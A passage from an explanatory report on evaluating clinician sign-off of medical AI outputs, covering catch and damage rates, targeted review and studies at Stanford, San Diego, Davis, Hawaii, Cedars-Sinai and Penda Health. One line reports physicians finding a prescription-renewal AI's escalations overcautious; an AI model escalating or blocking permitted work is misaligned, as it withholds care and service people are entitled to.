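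The net number of errors that review removes is the number reviewers fix minus the number they introduce. If a reviewer fixes 35% of wrong outputs, spoils 1% of right ones and spends two minutes on each output, removing one net error takes about 2.2 hours when the AI is wrong 7% of the time. At an error rate of 3%, just above break-even, it takes about 42 hours. Spending 42 hours to prevent a fatal overdose is easy to justify, but if the typical error is a wrong clinic address, the clinicians could do far more good elsewhere.

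Targeting can rescue review that does harm overall. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 16 of the wrong ones are among the 200 it is least confident about:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Net errors removed | Reviewer time per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 7.0 | 9.8 | −2.8 | No net gain |
| The 200 least confident | 5.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 hours |
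| The other 800 | 1.4 | 8.0 | −6.6 | No net gain |

Reviewing only the 200 doubtful drafts turns a small loss into a gain and takes a fifth of the time. The hospital would have to check that reviewers don't become more eager to make changes when they know every draft is doubtful.

Any such decision applies only to the version of the AI that the hospital tested. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after physicians found many escalations overcautious. That may be reasonable, but the 91% agreement rate would then apply only to the earlier version. The same would be true if the company added new drugs, as it hopes to.

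After an update, the hospital should first run the new version on saved cases that raters have already judged. It should then return to the previous stage of review for a fixed number of new outputs. If there are no serious errors in 300 outputs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the serious error rate. A hospital with a stricter limit will need to review more outputs. The hospital should also repeat the test with planted errors.

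## What hospital and clinic evaluations have measured

Hospitals and clinics have tried out AI on real messages, notes and treatment decisions since 2023. Five questions help to judge whether an evaluation of such a deployment measured the effect of clinician review:

1. Did anybody score the AI's output exactly as the AI produced it?
2. Did anybody score the signed version by the same standard?
3. Did the evaluation measure the catch rate?
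4. Did it measure the damage rate?
5. Did it link overrides to what happened to patients?

Scoring both versions of each output provides nearly all the data needed to calculate the catch rate and damage rate. Few published evaluations score both, and none of those below fully answers all five questions.

### Drafted replies to patients

The first large pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients ran in 2023 and mainly measured time and how clinicians felt. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. The clinicians sent 12,844 replies, 9,621 of which had an AI draft, and on average they used 20% of the drafts. They saved no time. But among the 73 who answered surveys before and after the pilot, the average score for task load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and for work exhaustion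 from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4.

The drop in task load is large for a tool that clinicians mostly didn't use. The pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys, so enthusiasm may explain some of the drop. Nobody scored the drafts or the sent replies for correctness. Clinicians may feel less exhausted because the drafts are good or because they have stopped checking them, and a survey about exhaustion can't distinguish the two.

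The University of California, San Diego, ran a better-controlled pilot, reported in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). Researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and tracked 70 colleagues who got none. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more reading time and 17.9% longer replies, but no significant change in writing time. The extra reading time could mean that physicians checked the drafts carefully, or only that they had more text to read.

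The published examples suggest that at least some physicians checked the drafts. One draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose that the pharmacy had in stock and suggested an appointment to discuss it. The physician instead asked what the patient thought about such a high dose and its side effects. The pilot could have measured the effect of review by having independent raters score a few hundred pairs of drafts and physician replies like this one.

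The San Diego pilot also shows that a sign-off is weak evidence of review. Replies carried a default statement that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. In one of the published examples, this statement was already in the AI's draft before the physician reviewed it.

Later studies filled few of these gaps. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, only seven of which took place in live record systems. One of the seven measured edit distance. None of the 23 involved patients who had received AI-drafted replies during a pilot. Most didn't report how well their raters agreed, and the few that did found low to moderate agreement.

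Two studies in the review come closer to testing clinicians' edits. Hong and colleagues had both the AI draft and the final reply for 42 real messages, but only one clinician judged them, and the aim was to test automated quality scores. In a simulation by Tailor and colleagues, specialists working with an AI draft gave higher-quality answers to 21 questions about the retina than either the AI or the specialists alone. This is evidence in favour of review, though the conditions were close to ideal because the specialists answered only a few questions in their own field. The test with 18 patient messages described earlier did measure a catch rate, but it was also a simulation.

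### Notes drafted from recorded visits

The 2026 reports on AI scribes measure more, but they still leave out the signed note. In the Davis pilot described earlier, Taylor and colleagues had physicians score 356 raw drafts of notes from their own visits, but nobody scored the notes that the physicians went on to sign. Omissions were the most common problem (18.0% of drafts), followed by invented information (11.5%) and real information that the AI had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person (9.3%). One draft included an incorrect instruction for the patient to keep taking the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

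Taylor and colleagues conclude that careful review "remains imperative" because 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm. That rate is evidence that something needs to catch these errors, but not that physicians catch them.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, by Harvey, Morita and colleagues, describes a three-month pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health in which 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes. Those who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes spent 21% less time on notes per appointment. The share of all participants reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, but the change was not significant.

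The Hawaii team asked the clinicians themselves to judge quality and safety. They rated accuracy favourably for 86.6% of 494 notes and unfavourably for 4.7%, and said that 21.1% needed no editing. The clinicians whose checking was in question therefore also decided whether the notes contained errors. A clinician who overlooks an invented symptom will rate the note as accurate and say it needed no editing.

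The Hawaii data also give a specific reason to distrust self-reports. The number of clinicians who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6. But the software's logs for the heaviest users showed a drop of only about four minutes a day, which was not significant. The two figures cover different groups, so they needn't match exactly, but if clinicians can misjudge their own hours by this much, their estimates of how much they edit may also be unreliable.

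The Irvine edit studies had the opposite gap, since they kept both versions of the notes but scored neither for correctness.

### An urgent care clinic that scored the AI and the physicians

The closest thing to a paired comparison in live care comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles. An AI system questioned patients by chat and made recommendations before they saw a physician. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared those recommendations with the physicians' final ones in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*. The comparison covered 461 visits, according to UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*.

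According to the summary by epocrates, the AI's and the physicians' recommendations agreed in 56.8% of visits. Adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. They rated the AI's better in 20.8% of visits and the physicians' better in 11.3%.

These percentages put limits on how often physicians corrected the AI's errors and how often they replaced its correct recommendations with worse ones. If only an optimal recommendation counts as correct, the AI was wrong in 22.9% of visits, and physicians reached an optimal decision in between 0% and 47% of those. They replaced between 13% and 27% of the AI's optimal recommendations with something worse. Overall, the final decisions were optimal in 10 fewer visits per 100 than the AI's recommendations.

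These results do not prove that sign-off harms patients. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have looked at them, so some of the apparent harm may come from physicians working alone. The adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI, and two of the study's authors have ties to K Health, a company that develops medical AI (HCPLive, 2025). Physicians may also have learned things during visits that never reached the record. But the study did score both the physicians and the AI, and a hospital could repeat it with blinded adjudicators and a log of which recommendations the physicians opened.

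Studies that use the clinician's answer as the standard can't show whether the clinician's review adds value. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a telemedicine study in which an AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. Agreement alone can't show who was right in the 40 or so encounters where they differed.

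### Penda Health: an AI that checks clinicians

The largest of these evaluations took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the record in the background as the clinical officer fills it in. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinical officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

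Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, 57 in total, and the other 49 worked without it. For those 49, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings but not showing them. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

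| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The reductions cover the main study period, which followed a month of getting used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

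The raters agreed poorly about individual visits. Their κ for whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, and their scores on a five-point scale were within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of cases. As explained earlier, this probably makes the measured reductions too small. AI graders found a larger reduction in treatment errors, 19% to 22%, but they were OpenAI models grading advice from another OpenAI model and might share its preferences. OpenAI also funded the study and employed several of its authors.

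This is good evidence that the tool helps clinicians, but it doesn't test clinician review. The AI checks a plan the clinician wrote, which is the reverse of sign-off. The study also had no AI-alone result.

Raters found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning still in place, and in 33.6% of those that ended green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46.2% and 20.5%. The warnings were informative but often wrong, since raters saw no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red diagnosis warning. These figures measure the quality of the warnings better than the quality of clinicians' decisions to override them, because they include shadow-mode visits, in which the clinician never saw the warning.

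### What passed review in sixteen Kenyan clinics

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. In the Kenyan safety study, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians examine 1,469 visits to 16 Penda clinics between July and September 2024 in which clinicians had requested this advice. Of the AI's responses, 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians appeared to adopt 67 of these 115 (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly.

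Penda's own quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient who had been harmed as a result. This is reassuring but not strong evidence. By the rule of three, finding no harm among 67 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.5%. Penda's records might also miss patients who went to another clinic.

Earlier in-house checks of this tool had been too generous. Korom and colleagues report that during the early rollout, Penda's quality team scored the advice in 99 randomly chosen visits and judged none of it unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the team and the outside physicians probably used different standards.

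The study shows how much harmful advice got past clinicians, which almost no other deployment has measured, but it doesn't measure the full effect of their review.

"Adopted" may overstate the AI's influence. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases classed as major, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then left the plan unchanged was counted as adopting harmful advice, although the clinician had made the error and the AI had failed to catch it.

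For the same reason, one of the paper's comparisons may be misleading. The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice, because they acted on 58% of the harmful advice, while the AI's help reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits where their first notes contained a safety problem. But following helpful advice meant changing the plan, whereas "following" harmful advice sometimes meant doing nothing, as busy people often do.

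The main gap is that the raters didn't score a version of each visit in which all the AI's advice had taken effect, so the final record can't be compared with an AI-alone result. That is why the same data can be read as a gain or a large loss, as shown earlier. The sample also left out visits in which nobody asked for advice, which were more than half of the total.

### Red alerts in a randomised trial

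The later Kenyan trial is the best recent example of an alert deployment. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the newer AI Consult. Treatment failure, the main outcome described earlier, was slightly more common with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

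A panel of family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 cases.

That leaves 716 unjustified decisions. Since clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, at least 484 of these decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Most likely, they followed part of a sound recommendation and ignored the rest. If so, an evaluation that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would miss the most common way these clinicians lost the benefit of good advice.

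The trial included only 42 unsafe alerts, so the margin of error for the catch rate was at least about ±15 percentage points. It also compared treatment failure between groups of clinicians, not between followed and rejected alerts.

### The five answers in one table

The table adds two hospital deployments from earlier sections: the Swedish screening study by Dembrower and colleagues and the dose alerts that Wong and colleagues studied in intensive care.

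| Deployment | AI output scored? | Signed version scored the same way? | Catch rate? | Damage rate? | Overrides linked to outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford messages | No | No | No | No | No |
| San Diego messages | No | No | No | No | No |
| Davis notes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hawaii notes | Only by their users | No | No | No | No |
| Cedars-Sinai urgent care | Yes | Yes, but not blinded | Only a range | Only a range | No |
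| Penda, 39,849 visits | Only the warning colours | Final record only | No | No | No |
| Penda, safety study | Yes | Partly | For harmful advice | Partly | For harmful advice |
| Penda, randomised trial | Red alerts only | No | Too few unsafe alerts | Partly | No |
| Swedish breast screening | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Only for women called back |
| Intensive care dose alerts | Overridden alerts only | No | No | No | Yes |

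The evaluations of drafted text are the weakest. They measured clinicians' time because they come from pilots of tools that hospitals bought to save it. The evaluations of diagnoses and treatment have more entries in the first two columns, probably because clinical researchers are used to asking whether a decision was right. The evaluations of screening are strong because a biopsy eventually establishes the correct diagnosis in many cases.

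The damage rate has the least data of the three measures of review. People who run pilots worry about bad AI outputs, so they check whether clinicians stopped them, but hardly any check whether clinicians made good outputs worse. An evaluation of only bad outputs can show that review helps or has no effect, but it can't show that review does harm.

The only full "yes" for outcomes belongs to an older, rule-based system, and even there the fourfold difference in injuries rested on one patient.

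### Why the measures are missing

Often the drafts no longer exist, or the hospital can't access them. The missing editing data at Davis, described earlier, are one example. In Hawaii, the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. This protects patients' privacy, but it also destroys the best evidence of what the patient said, so nobody can later check whether the draft or the signed note was right.

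Judging correctness also takes a lot of physicians' time. Korom and colleagues needed 7,053 physician ratings, including a second rating for about a quarter of the visits. At ten minutes each, the ratings would take almost 1,200 hours, and rating an AI-alone version of every visit as well would have doubled that. For the safety study, Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 162 applications to choose 30 physicians, then trained and tested them. The AI's advice on all 1,469 visits cost $7.81. Hospitals will be tempted to skip judging the output when producing it costs so much less.

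Outside a few experiments such as the Utah pilots, hospitals also aren't allowed to let these outputs take effect without review, which is why nobody knows how patients would fare with the AI alone. This restriction doesn't justify the gaps in the first four columns, because anyone with access to the data can score a draft that never reached a patient.

Evaluations also reflect what buyers want to know. Tai-Seale and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages, and Harvey and colleagues set out mainly to measure time savings. It is sensible for a hospital deciding whether to pay for a tool to ask about time savings, and it can measure them almost for free from its record system's logs. Finding out that clinicians miss half of the serious errors would be expensive and would put the hospital in an awkward position.

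Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and hospitals would monitor AI tools continuously unless a regulator required it. Real-world evaluation is scarce in research too. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

### The minimum data to keep

A hospital that can't afford a proper evaluation now can still make one possible later. For each output, it should keep:

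- the AI's first version, unaltered, with the time and the version of the model and its instructions
- the information the AI had, such as the patient's message and the parts of the record it read
- the signed text or final decision, with a code for the clinician and the times when they opened and signed it
- whether the clinician accepted, partly accepted, changed, rejected or never opened the output, and the reason for any rejection
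- later events within a fixed period, such as return visits, hospital stays, corrected prescriptions and test results that settle a diagnosis

The hospital should keep the drafts that clinicians didn't use, along with what they wrote instead. At Stanford, clinicians didn't use about four-fifths of the drafts. If some clinicians don't have the tool yet, the hospital can run it in shadow mode for them to record what the AI would have done.

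Storing the text is easy. The Hawaii notes averaged about 6,100 characters among heavy users, so the draft and final versions of all 25,600 notes would take up roughly 300 megabytes. Penda's managers could already see the AI's input, its output and the final record for more than 8,000 model calls a day.

Recordings are more sensitive and much bigger. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few hundred, with patients' permission, and delete each one once raters have finished with it. The hospital must choose them at random before anybody sees the notes, or it will end up with recordings of the visits that somebody complained about.

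The Davis pilot would have needed little more data to measure what physician review adds. Physicians found no problem in 242 of the 356 drafts and at least one in the other 114, and filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. If the hospital had also kept the signed notes and the recordings, independent raters could have checked both the drafts and the signed notes against the recordings. If physicians had fixed 60% of the 114 faulty drafts, the hospital would have known the catch rate to within about 9 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between physicians. The 242 sound drafts would have given a first rough estimate of the damage rate.
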